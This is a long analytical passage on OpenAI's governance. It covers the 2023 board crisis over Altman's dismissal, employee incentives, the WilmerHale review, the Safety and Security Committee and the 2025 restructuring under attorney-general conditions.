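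People on a fixed salary tend to prefer a stable employer, while people with a lot of equity are more willing to see the company take risks because they share in any gains. OpenAI's staff also had little to fear from quitting, since the market for AI developers was booming. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off OpenAI's access to its servers. The directors could be aware of that danger without Microsoft making the threat.

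The order of events mostly fits this explanation. Employees began threatening to resign on Friday evening, about two days before Microsoft publicly offered to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. The offer made this existing threat more believable, because employees could now leave together and carry on with the same work.

Nobody knows how many of the employees who signed the letter threatening to resign would have done so. Signing did not commit them to leaving, and the board gave way before most of the staff had to choose. The directors also got concessions in return, which suggests they still had some authority.

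### The tender offer

Many employees had a lot of money at stake that week. Because OpenAI was a private company, they could not sell their stakes on a stock exchange and had to wait for an occasional tender offer. Thrive Capital was preparing to lead one at a price that, according to press reports, valued the whole company at about $86 billion, although the buyers would have paid only a small fraction of that amount. The previous sale had valued OpenAI at $29 billion. A commentator in Fortune (2023) credited Altman with arranging the Thrive offer and described it as a chance for employees to cash out.

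Suppose an engineer holds units that were worth $1 million at the $29 billion valuation. At the new $86 billion valuation, the units would be worth about $2.97 million (86 ÷ 29 × $1 million) if the engineer still owns the same fraction of the company. The engineer plans to sell a third of them and keep the rest.

| What happens next | Cash from the sale | Value of what the engineer still holds | Total |
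|---|---|---|---|
| The sale goes ahead at $86 billion | $0.99 million | $1.98 million | $2.97 million |
| The buyers withdraw and the valuation falls back to $29 billion | None | $1 million | $1 million |
| OpenAI collapses and the units become worthless | None | None | None |
| The engineer joins Microsoft, which replaces the units in full | None at first | $2.97 million in promised pay | $2.97 million |

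A total loss was plausible. According to *Amoral Drift*, outside investors were pulling out of sales of employees' equity and considering valuing their own stakes at zero.

Suppose the engineer puts the chance of a collapse at 40% if Altman stays away and 5% if he returns. Ignoring other outcomes, his return is worth 35% of $2.97 million to the engineer, or about $1.04 million. This is a strong reason to want him back but a much weaker reason to sign a letter, because one signature among 700 hardly changes the odds. But signing had little downside, and refusing may have been awkward when nearly every colleague had signed.

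The possibility of moving to Microsoft complicates the argument about money. Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost $25 billion, including replacing the equity that OpenAI had promised them. Employees who knew about this plan and trusted it had little to lose by leaving, so their threat to leave was credible. But they also had less reason to fear for their savings if Altman did not return. The public evidence does not show how many employees knew about the plan when they signed.

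The sale went ahead despite the crisis and closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion. The earlier valuation was $29 billion, so employees' stakes had almost tripled in value. That is a rise of about 176%, not the nearly 300% given in *Amoral Drift*.

### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced the term "amoral drift" in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). It describes how a takeover market can push a public company to drop a costly moral commitment, even when most of its shareholders support that commitment.

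In their example, a company can make a profit of $100 without polluting, or $150 while causing $60 of damage to other people. The clean option is better for society, because $150 minus $60 is only $90. Each shareholder gives some weight, λ, to damage that they feel responsible for, where 0 means they ignore it and 1 means they count it in full. A shareholder votes for the clean option if

clean profit > dirty profit − λ × damage.

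With these numbers, λ has to be more than 5/6. If most shareholders have a λ of 0.9, the clean option would win a vote.

A bidder who cares only about money then offers to buy the shares at a price that values the company at, say, $120, and announces that after getting a majority, they will force out the remaining shareholders at a lower price, say $110. Each shareholder is too small to affect the result and so does not feel responsible for it. Those who sell get the higher price if the bid succeeds, and if it fails, they have sold at $120 and can buy back at $100. Selling is better either way, so even people who would have voted for the clean option sell. The bidder takes over, switches to the dirty option and makes $30. Nobody has a reason to do the reverse, since buying a dirty company for $150 and cleaning it up loses $50.

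Hart and Zingales note that Delaware law now makes this kind of bid difficult, if not impossible. They think the drift may persist mainly because directors wrongly believe they have a legal duty to maximise share value. Neither mechanism fits OpenAI well, because nobody could buy control of the nonprofit and its directors knew they did not have to maximise profit.

OpenAI had adopted one of the remedies that Hart and Zingales considered, a board of like-minded people who choose their own successors. They thought it worked well in charitable foundations, which face little outside pressure to be efficient, and less well in companies. They also mention companies in which a foundation owns a large block of shares, such as the brewer Carlsberg. OpenAI's arrangement was similar, but it placed a foundation-style board over a company that depended on outsiders for billions of dollars. *Amoral Drift*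 cites evidence that such firms resist the profit motive better when the foundation's directors are somewhat separate from the company's managers. In November 2023, half of OpenAI's directors worked at the company.

Within weeks of the crisis, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita drew five lessons from it in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023). One, as Board Agenda reported, was that even a creative structure will have difficulty containing the profit motive. Tallarita thought a "waterproof" design might be possible but that no corporate planner had found one. He also argued that independence from investors and executives is not enough, because directors need some positive encouragement to pursue the social goal.

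Tallarita compared Microsoft's plan to hire Altman to "buying" OpenAI without paying its shareholders, according to a review of his article on Jotwell, where law professors discuss recent scholarship. However strictly a company limits itself, another firm can hire its employees and put them to work without those limits. Such hiring comes closer to the takeover that Hart and Zingales described. The bidder approaches employees rather than shareholders, and each employee can reason that OpenAI will survive or collapse whatever they do. But the plan would have been expensive. Microsoft expected it to cost roughly $25 billion, and it would have badly damaged Microsoft's own investment in OpenAI, which may be why Nadella preferred that Altman return.

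*Amoral Drift* adds that OpenAI had weakened its shareholders but, through equity, had given a shareholder's motives to the employees it most needed to keep. The chapter acknowledges that this is speculative, and its evidence concerns employees' incentives rather than what they were thinking. If it is right, part of the remedy is to change how employees are paid. The chapter suggests that they could receive more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it does not. But safety is hard to measure, and whoever measures it would have great influence over people's pay. Such awards also typically pay out after about three years, while some of the harms might take decades to appear.

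### Why people signed

Only a few signatories have explained under oath why they signed, and the best-known explanation has little to do with money. Rosie Campbell, the former safety employee, told the jury in *Musk v. Altman* that she signed only because she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft. According to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, she thought Microsoft would be even less committed to AI safety and saw Altman's return as the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart.

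Hart and Zingales raise a similar dilemma about competition when they ask whether it is acceptable to do something harmful that a rival would do anyway. Campbell seems to have accepted an outcome she disliked because the alternative looked worse. Piedmont Exedra reports that she was also uneasy about the settlement, concerned that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones.

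Campbell testified more than two years later, as a witness for Musk. She had left OpenAI because it closed the safety teams whose work she valued, and she may remember her motives as purer than they were. But her account is plausible, since the letter's signers explicitly threatened to move to Microsoft.

Sutskever similarly testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed, Fortune reports. In his 2025 deposition, a lawyer asked whether he had worried that weekend about losing his equity, and he said he had not. He had a larger financial stake than almost anyone else on the staff, so his answer is either evidence against the money explanation or self-serving.

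Employees also heard much more from Altman's side than from the board's. McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup." Her evidence is second-hand, but the board had told employees almost nothing that would counter such a claim.

Testimony from Campbell, a safety specialist, and Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, shows that some people signed because they feared a collapse, so not all 745 signatures expressed confidence in Altman. Because the two were unusual signatories, their testimony cannot establish what most of their colleagues wanted.

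Fear of this kind can reinforce itself. Suppose, to simplify, that every employee would prefer to do what most colleagues do, whether that is staying or leaving. Most of OpenAI's staff could then end up staying or leaving, depending on what they expected of each other in the first day or two. An employee with no opinion about Altman would have good reason to sign the employees' letter once a few hundred others had done so. This makes the exit threat a little less inevitable than it looks in hindsight, and the directors' handling of the announcement more important.

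### A workable decision, badly carried out

Sutskever is the main insider who criticised the directors' handling of the dismissal. In his deposition he said the process was rushed because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters. At the trial, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, he also criticised his colleagues for accepting "legal advice that wasn't very good". He had an interest in blaming the process, since he had proposed the dismissal and then publicly regretted it. But he was criticising a board he had sat on, and his account agrees with what investigators later found.

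The lawyer questioning Sutskever mentioned a press report that he had expected employees to cheer. Sutskever said he had not expected that, but had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". *Amoral Drift* suggests that the board may have misread the staff because it was so far from their daily work. That could apply to Toner and McCauley, who, as far as Sutskever could remember, lived away from the office for at least part of the time or attended some meetings remotely. It can hardly explain Sutskever's own serious misjudgement, because he was the chief scientist and worked with the staff.

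In its published summary of WilmerHale's investigation, OpenAI reported that the old board had expected Altman's dismissal to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. It said the directors had acted on an "abridged timeframe", without warning important outsiders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.

An earlier explanation might have helped, and the directors could have given one without publishing Sutskever's memo or exposing Murati as a source. They knew firsthand that nobody had told the board about the launch of ChatGPT, and they had emails with Altman about the startup fund. McCauley knew that she had never suggested Toner should resign. If the directors had described these episodes on Friday, employees could not have complained that the board offered no evidence.

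Some people would probably have been unimpressed by the directors' examples. A company that had just launched its most successful product might not have cared much that the directors first read about the launch on Twitter. Each example also looks small on its own. Toner told the court that the directors' phrase was "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause", and a pattern is harder to explain in a blog post than a single offence. The directors may also have had legal reasons for saying little, since a detailed public accusation could have led to a lawsuit.

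A better-prepared successor might have made more difference. The board gave Murati less than a day's notice and seems to have assumed that someone who had complained about Altman would defend his dismissal. Before voting, the directors could have asked her whether she would tell the staff that she had contributed to the decision. If she had refused, they would have found out on Thursday instead of Sunday that they had no successor who would back them. They could also have recruited an outsider in advance to speak to employees on Friday and to the buyers in the tender offer over the weekend.

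All of this preparation would have required telling more people, which would have risked alerting Altman. The directors' secrecy protected their chance to vote but left them with no allies afterwards. They might have done better to open an inquiry and put Altman on leave while it ran. Employees would have had less reason to resign over a leave with a fixed end, though Altman could have spent it gathering support. The board did get an inquiry, but only after the dismissal had failed, which in STPA terms is a command given out of order.

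It is impossible to know whether the removal would have held if the board had handled it better. A more experienced board might have dismissed Altman successfully, or might have realised that it could not and never tried. But the staff objected partly to the process, and the board never gave Nadella a fuller explanation, so the directors needlessly increased the pressure on themselves.

### Whether the decision was wrong

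Two business-school professors warned in a commentary for IMD, *OpenAI* (November 2023), against judging the decision by its execution: "Just because the four acted clumsily does not mean they were wrong." The main later evidence on whether they were wrong is the WilmerHale review.

WilmerHale's lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews with former directors, executives, the old board's advisers and others. The review covered the management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board, and others that the lawyers identified. OpenAI published a summary of the findings on 8 March 2024.

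According to the summary, the board dismissed Altman because trust between him and the directors had broken down. The directors were not acting on worries about how safe or secure OpenAI's products were, how fast it was developing them, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

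This last phrase is easy to misread, because conduct can justify a dismissal without making it compulsory. A board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts, even if another board would have kept him. In its summary, OpenAI did not state whether WilmerHale thought the dismissal was a reasonable choice, or whether Altman had misled anyone. WilmerHale found that the announcement of 17 November accurately set out the directors' decision and reasons. This helps to rule out a hidden motive, but it is not quite a finding that Altman had failed to be candid.

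The finding about safety undermines the theory, floated in the IMD commentary, that the directors had reacted to a breakthrough on the way to AGI. Toner's testimony also counts against it. According to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, she said the board was not primarily worried about ChatGPT's safety and that investor relationships had "exacerbated" the issues it was worried about. But several of the disputes concerned what Altman had said about safety reviews. Even with no complaint about any particular model, the directors could have concluded that they could not oversee safety through a chief executive they did not trust.

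OpenAI has not published a full report. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) refers to an "investigation report" that OpenAI withheld, but the summary mentions only briefings to the special committee, so WilmerHale may not have written one. Either way, outsiders have only the few paragraphs of conclusions that OpenAI chose to release, and they cannot check how the lawyers dealt with the disagreement between Altman and Murati over GPT-4 Turbo or with any of the other episodes.

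Altman's rehiring was part of the deal that had made Taylor and Summers directors. After receiving the findings, they recommended that the full board endorse it. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt the two men's independence but was too far removed to judge the investigation. Nothing public suggests that Taylor and Summers interfered with the investigation, but a finding that the dismissal had been right would have been very awkward for them.

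In later testimony, Toner and McCauley both gave a harsher account than the summary's, attributing the loss of trust to Altman's dishonesty and resistance to oversight, not merely to a bad relationship.

The available evidence suggests that the directors had enough reason to doubt what Altman told them and had the authority to dismiss him for it. But they had not checked the more serious accusations well enough to know whether dismissal was the best response. The IMD commentary argued that AI safety was the clear loser from the affair, because people with serious concerns about it would struggle to be taken seriously. If the directors could have foreseen that, it counts against their decision to dismiss him as well as how they carried it out.

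A mistaken decision would not by itself explain why the board reversed it, because boards fairly often dismiss chief executives for poor reasons and the dismissals hold. Most of the people who pushed for Altman's return did not know what the directors knew, so they could not have been responding to a weakness in the evidence. Sutskever, who knew the evidence better than anyone, changed sides because of what was happening to the company. At the trial he still defended the reason for the dismissal, saying that an environment where executives lack correct information is not "conducive to reach any grand goal".

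### What the board kept

The directors reversed Altman's dismissal as chief executive but not everything else they had decided on 16 November. He and Brockman lost their seats on the board, and Altman agreed to an investigation of the events. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) reported that he regained his seat on 8 March 2024. He was therefore off the board for 112 days. Brockman did not return to the board with him.

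Three new outside directors joined at the same time: Sue Desmond-Hellmann; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. OpenAI also announced governance reforms. The balance of the board had changed a good deal since the crisis.

| | 16 November 2023 | After 8 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | 6 | 7 |
| Directors who worked at OpenAI | 3 | 1 |
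| Directors from outside | 3 | 6 |
| Votes needed to remove a director, if simple majority rule still applied | 4 | 4 |
| Could the outsiders do it alone? | No | Yes, with two to spare |

The outside directors could now remove Altman without help from anyone who worked for him. This made the new board more independent, at least formally, than the one that had fired him, which is the best evidence that the earlier directors partly succeeded.

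However, independence from management is only part of what they wanted. Toner and McCauley were gone, and OpenAI's description of the three new directors emphasised their experience of leading large organisations, not of AI safety. Tallarita thought an AI company's directors should differ more than usual from each other and from its developers in how they see the risks, which he called "cognitive distance". In his view, the old board may have had too little of this distance because it included so many AI experts, and the new one because it was full of mainstream business people.

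The investigation also did less than the old directors had presumably hoped. It gave Altman's critics their first formal hearing, but the new board used the result to express "full confidence" in him. Any future board would also know how the staff had reacted the last time. The power to remove the chief executive may be harder to use after one failed attempt, even if it looks formally stronger, although a board that had learned from the mistakes of 2023 might use it better.

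### Four conditions for control

Leveson's four conditions for a controller help to separate the explanations. Each explanation points to a weakness in a different condition.

| Explanation | Condition in question | What would have had to be different |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and suppliers could leave | Ability to act | OpenAI would have needed people willing to work under a new chief executive, and suppliers willing to support one |
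| The directors carried out the decision badly | Model | The directors would have needed a realistic forecast of how people would react, and a plan for it |
| The decision was wrong | Ability to observe | The directors would have needed records or interviews to establish which accusations were true |
| The board partly succeeded | Goal | The directors would have needed to agree on what the dismissal was meant to achieve |

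The directors could use their power of dismissal only as far as several hundred people would tolerate, and they did not know how far that was. The failure seems to have come mainly from the combination of these conditions. With a better model, the directors might have prepared the staff or chosen a milder measure, and they could have withstood a bad forecast if they had depended less on the staff and Microsoft.

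The directors failed completely if their goal was to have a different chief executive, but they partly succeeded if it was to have a board that could supervise whoever held the job. They never turned either aim into a definite safety constraint, such as a rule that the DSB's decisions must reach the board directly. They could have judged each offer in the negotiations against such a rule, but instead they bargained mostly over who would sit on the board.

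The control loop fits what happened next less well. The people under the board's control at OpenAI organised themselves over a weekend, demanded that the board resign and proposed replacements. Disobedience alone would fit the theory, since STPA covers commands that nobody carries out. But the lower level was also setting conditions for the level above it, which the controlled process in a simple loop, such as a room with a thermostat, cannot do.

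Unlike a physical process, the company also included people who had their own model of the board and could try to stop a command before it was given. Sutskever kept his memo from Altman because he expected Altman to block the board's plans if Altman learned of them. An engineer could redraw the diagram with arrows in both directions, treating the staff and Microsoft as controllers of the board. This would be more accurate, but it would lose some of the simplicity that made the loop useful, because it would no longer show clearly who was supposed to keep whom within limits.

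It is also unclear whether a controller should be impossible to replace. OpenAI's directors chose their own successors, and hardly anyone outside the board had the legal standing to challenge them. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter object to this arrangement because OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from investors who want profits, then let "self-appointed" individuals decide how much profit to give up. Shareholders in an ordinary company can vote out directors who make a serious mistake. OpenAI's employees and investors had no such vote, so when they thought the board had made a serious mistake, their main recourse was to threaten to leave or to withdraw their money.

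## New powers and legal conditions for OpenAI's board, 2023 to 2025

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive but had no procedure for blocking the release of an individual product. OpenAI created one within weeks and gave much of the responsibility for it to a board committee in 2024. In December 2024 it announced a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. After long negotiations with two state attorneys general, OpenAI agreed to keep the committee, and its power to stop a release, inside the nonprofit.

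### The path of a release decision

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework is a policy for models that might contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. It set out a path for each decision:

1. A testing team measures how dangerous the model is, with and without its safeguards, and writes a report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff from different parts of the company, reviews the report and recommends what to do.
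3. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive has chosen, makes the decision.
4. The board, which receives the same reports as the leadership, can reverse that decision.

The testers scored each model from low to critical. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with its safeguards in place, so a model that scored high without them might still qualify.

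The reports were probably the most valuable part for the directors. In 2023 they had relied on Altman to tell them what had passed review, but now the Safety Advisory Group would send its findings to the board and the leadership at the same time. However, everyone involved below the board still worked for the chief executive, and the leadership could decide without waiting for the group's advice. The board also remained an active control, because the leadership's decision stood unless the directors intervened.

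OpenAI can rewrite this policy, and did so in April 2025, replacing the four scores with two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

### The Safety and Security Committee

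The board set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. Bret Taylor chaired it, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. The committee advised the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety practices. Altman's membership was a weakness because he was responsible for the release decisions the committee would examine.

In September 2024 the board turned the SSC into an independent oversight committee, and Altman and Taylor left it. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and researches AI safety, became chair. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined D'Angelo and Seligman as a member. OpenAI announced that the committee could delay a release until its safety concerns were addressed.

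The directors granted these powers in a written consent dated 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) quotes one line, which makes the committee responsible for "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of OpenAI and the companies it controls. Under the April 2025 version of the framework, the committee can also review the leadership's decisions and demand information, and the board can still reverse a decision.

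OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) lists other changes. After the crisis, the board tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and opened a whistleblower hotline, and Microsoft gave up its observer's seat in July 2024. A hotline could have helped in 2023, when the directors' main informants were afraid of alerting Altman, but its value depends on who reads the complaints.

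### A plan to end nonprofit control

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced that it wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder, and its own staff would work on charitable projects in health care, education and science. OpenAI did not mention any role for the nonprofit in AI safety.

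The main reason was money. OpenAI told California's attorney general that many potential investors had turned it down because it could not offer them ordinary shares. Those who did invest had made their money "conditioned on near-term structure changes". Sherwood News' *OpenAI completes its restructuring* reports that OpenAI risked losing $20 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank if it missed a deadline at the end of 2025. Investors were now using the terms of their investments to press for a different kind of board, after investors had tried to reverse one of its decisions in 2023.

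Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, when news of the plan first appeared, and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. Elon Musk asked a federal court to block the plan, partly because OpenAI did not yet have approval from the attorneys general. The court refused, as OpenAI (2026) noted in a later filing. In February 2025 Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit, a bid that OpenAI's lawyers called a "sham".

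In April a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Former employees filed a brief in Musk's case calling the nonprofit's control a "fundamental safeguard", and Not For Private Gain published its open letter against the plan.

OpenAI gave way on 5 May 2025 and said the nonprofit would control the for-profit arm, which would still become a PBC. It said its board had decided this after talking to civic leaders and the offices of the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer, argued in 80,000 Hours' *The nonprofit refuses to die* (2025) that support from public advocates had helped the officials. He had campaigned against the plan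 himself, so he is not a neutral judge of the advocates' influence.

Ten days after the reversal, OpenAI's lawyers responded to the April petitioners, objecting that the petitioners wanted to stop a restructuring "that is not being contemplated". This was true by then, but OpenAI had been pursuing that restructuring when the petitioners wrote.

After OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would receive a stake worth more than $100 billion, the consumer group Public Citizen urged both attorneys general to reject the deal. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, regardless of the nonprofit's formal powers.

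OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The comparison below draws on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), whose signatories opposed the restructuring but considered the result much better than the original plan.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
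|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| What the nonprofit controls | The whole business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Safety and security decisions, and who sits on the PBC's board |
| What the attorneys general can supervise | Everything the nonprofit controls | Very little of the business | The nonprofit's remaining powers, and OpenAI's promises to them |
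| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No, apart from its powers over safety and directors |
| The nonprofit's financial stake | About 2% by press reports, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9% to 19%, by press reports | 26%, plus a right to more shares later |

The board also lost its power to end Microsoft's rights to new technology by declaring that OpenAI had reached AGI. Transformer reports that an independent expert panel must now verify any such declaration, and that Microsoft keeps its access to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if they reach human-level intelligence.

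### Who owns OpenAI

At completion, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the PBC, the Foundation 26%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies the whole company was worth $500 billion.

The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That would take growth of about 17% a year. The further the price rises above that level, the more shares the Foundation gets.

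OpenAI's description of its new structure gives only the October 2025 percentages. A spreadsheet that began circulating in April 2026 lists Microsoft at 26.79%, the Foundation at 25.8% and SoftBank at 11.66%, according to Particle News' *Leaked OpenAI cap table shows Microsoft's 17x gain*. The spreadsheet is a reconstruction, and its percentages look doubtful because OpenAI had just raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If that valuation includes the new money and all of it bought new shares, the new investors would own about 14% of the company, and the Foundation's October 2025 stake of 26% would have shrunk to around 22%.

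The value of the Foundation's holding is better documented. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report on a tax filing, according to which the Foundation had $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares at the end of 2025. It began that year with about $14 million on hand.

The Foundation controls the PBC through a special class of stock, Class N, which gives it the right to appoint the PBC's directors no matter how small its financial stake becomes.

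### What the attorneys general required

Bonta's office signed a Memorandum of Understanding with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day. The safety conditions are nearly the same in both documents.

| Subject | California clause | Delaware paragraph | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing directors | 2 | 1 | Only the nonprofit's board appoints the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them |
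| Mission-only decisions | 8 | 6 | On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests or anything else |
| Role of the SSC | 9 | 7 | The SSC stays a committee of the nonprofit and oversees safety and security across OpenAI |
| The SSC's chair | 10 | 8 | The chair is not a PBC director but may observe all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees, and receives the information its directors get |
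| Halting a release | 11 | 9 | The SSC can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it |
| Separate directors | 14 | 12 | Within a year, a second director sits only on the nonprofit's board |
| Public reporting | 17 | 15 | The PBC reports publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year |
| Meetings with officials | 18 | 16 | Members of a nonprofit board committee are available twice a year, and senior PBC staff every quarter |
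| Notice of changes | 19 | 17 | The nonprofit gives notice before it agrees to major changes in control or mission |

**Mission-only decisions.** Suppose delaying a model by a month would cost OpenAI $500 million and slightly reduce the risk of a serious accident. Directors of an ordinary PBC may weigh profit against the public benefit, so they could reasonably decide against the delay. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider the $500 million, though they could still argue that a delay would harm the mission in some other way, for example by letting a less careful rival get ahead.

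The rule's scope therefore depends on what counts as a safety or security issue. The category includes everything the SSC's members do in that role, but the public documents do not define it further. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering other decisions where profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

The SSC can halt a release, a power the directors lacked in 2023. It can do so even when a model has passed every test in the Preparedness Framework, so managers could not get around the committee by loosening the thresholds.

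It is less clear what happens if the committee does nothing. Under clause 9, a contract between the Foundation and the PBC must give the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security, consistent with earlier practice. If this means every major model needs the committee's consent, the SSC is a passive control, and a late or missing report would keep a model off the market. If it means only that the committee may object, a model is released unless the committee does so. Neither the September 2024 consent nor the contract is public, so outsiders cannot tell which reading is right.

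As chair of the SSC, Kolter receives everything regularly shared with the PBC's directors, plus any other material they get about AI safety and security. This would have been little help in 2023, because managers did not tell the directors enough. Clause 13 may be more useful because it requires the PBC to give the nonprofit reasonable access to its research, models and employees. If the two disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides. A committee that doubts a report could presumably use this clause to question the people who did the tests.

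**Removing directors.** Only the Foundation can appoint the PBC's directors, but it shares the power to remove them with other shareholders. Under the PBC's founding certificate, a director can be removed by two-thirds of the shareholders' votes, although shareholders other than the Foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that investors could use this power to remove directors they think care too much about the mission.

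However, the threshold is high. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal with its 26%, the motion needs about 90% of the other votes. It would fail without Microsoft's support, because the remaining shareholders held only 47% at completion. The Foundation would also choose the replacement.

**Notice to the attorneys general.** OpenAI must give California Attorney General Bonta 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a material reduction in the rights of its special shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Bonta's office can hire experts to review these notices at the nonprofit's expense. OpenAI must also give him advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority. Delaware Attorney General Jennings gets advance notice of significant governance changes. These terms should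 make it hard for OpenAI to dismantle the structure quietly, but they do not require it to tell either office about a planned release or a disagreement over one.

Under clause 4, the PBC must publish the OpenAI Charter and use its principles to carry out the mission. Those principles include a promise to help a safer rival. An official in Jennings' office called the Charter one of the key concessions. But the promise is not in the PBC's founding certificate, and according to Not For Private Gain, it would have to be there to bind the company legally. The memorandum also does not specify whether OpenAI may replace the Charter with principles that omit the promise, such as those of April 2026.

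### Two boards with almost the same members

The most common objection is that the Foundation supervises a board made up of its own directors. At completion, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. These directors must serve the Foundation's mission and the public, but on the PBC's board they must also consider investors whenever an issue is not about safety or security. They would also have to dismiss themselves if they thought the PBC's board had neglected the mission.

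Not For Private Gain concludes that the power to appoint and remove directors would be "effectively meaningless" if the people on both boards were loyal mainly to the PBC. The power might then mostly protect those people from large shareholders. In February 2025, around the time of Musk's bid, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to defend against a hostile takeover.

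OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance" and to make sure that the mission and commercial success advance together. This argument has some merit. Two separate boards could give managers conflicting orders, and a Foundation director who also sits on the PBC's board learns much more about the business than an outsider would. The overlap can therefore improve a board's feedback, but it can also make the board less independent.

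The attorneys general seem to have accepted the overlap and tried to limit its effects. Directors who sit on both boards must be trained yearly on their separate duties, and neither Kolter nor the second separate director may join the PBC's board. Jennings said the agreed structure "requires primacy for safety and security", and Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI. Neither official appears to have directly answered the complaint that people will struggle to supervise themselves. Training can remind directors which duty applies, but those on both boards still serve with the same colleagues.

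The second separate director is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom the old board had considered as a candidate in 2023. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would also join the SSC and attend the PBC's board only as a non-voting observer. His appointment fits Delaware's condition that two Foundation directors stay off the PBC's board. California's clause refers to "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit. A strict reading might require someone who was already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025, but it would be odd to object to a new director who had never served the PBC.

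Critics also doubt that the directors are independent enough. A majority of the PBC's board must be independent, but the board itself decides who qualifies. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that OpenAI counts some directors as independent although they have ties to it through other organisations.

The SSC may also lack capacity. At the time of the restructuring it had four part-time members and no permanent staff, and Whitmer thought that leaving the job to "four volunteer corporate directors" would be a big failure. He considered the four a reasonable team, but expected them to come under great pressure if they tried to block a product worth billions of dollars. Under Clause 13, the nonprofit can ask for staff and other resources, but it doesn't have to.

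The warrant may lead the Foundation's directors to favor speed when a model's safety is uncertain, because it gives the Foundation more shares if the PBC grows very quickly. The old structure created a similar incentive, since the nonprofit would have received all profits above the caps. The directors do not personally own the Foundation's shares, but the Foundation has promised $25 billion for work on disease and on protecting society from the risks of AI, and a director could sincerely believe that a richer Foundation would do more good.

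### *Musk v. Altman*

While the attorneys general negotiated, Musk was trying to enforce the mission himself through a federal lawsuit he had filed as a former donor in August 2024. He alleged that Altman and Greg Brockman had taken the $38 million he gave to a charity and used it to build a for-profit company worth $800 billion. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared this to a museum's gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

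By the trial in spring 2026, Musk's claims against OpenAI and its leaders were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. He wanted the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, remove Altman from the board and order the defendants to pay billions of dollars. One of his experts traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) put the demand at $150 billion, which would have gone to a charitable trust.

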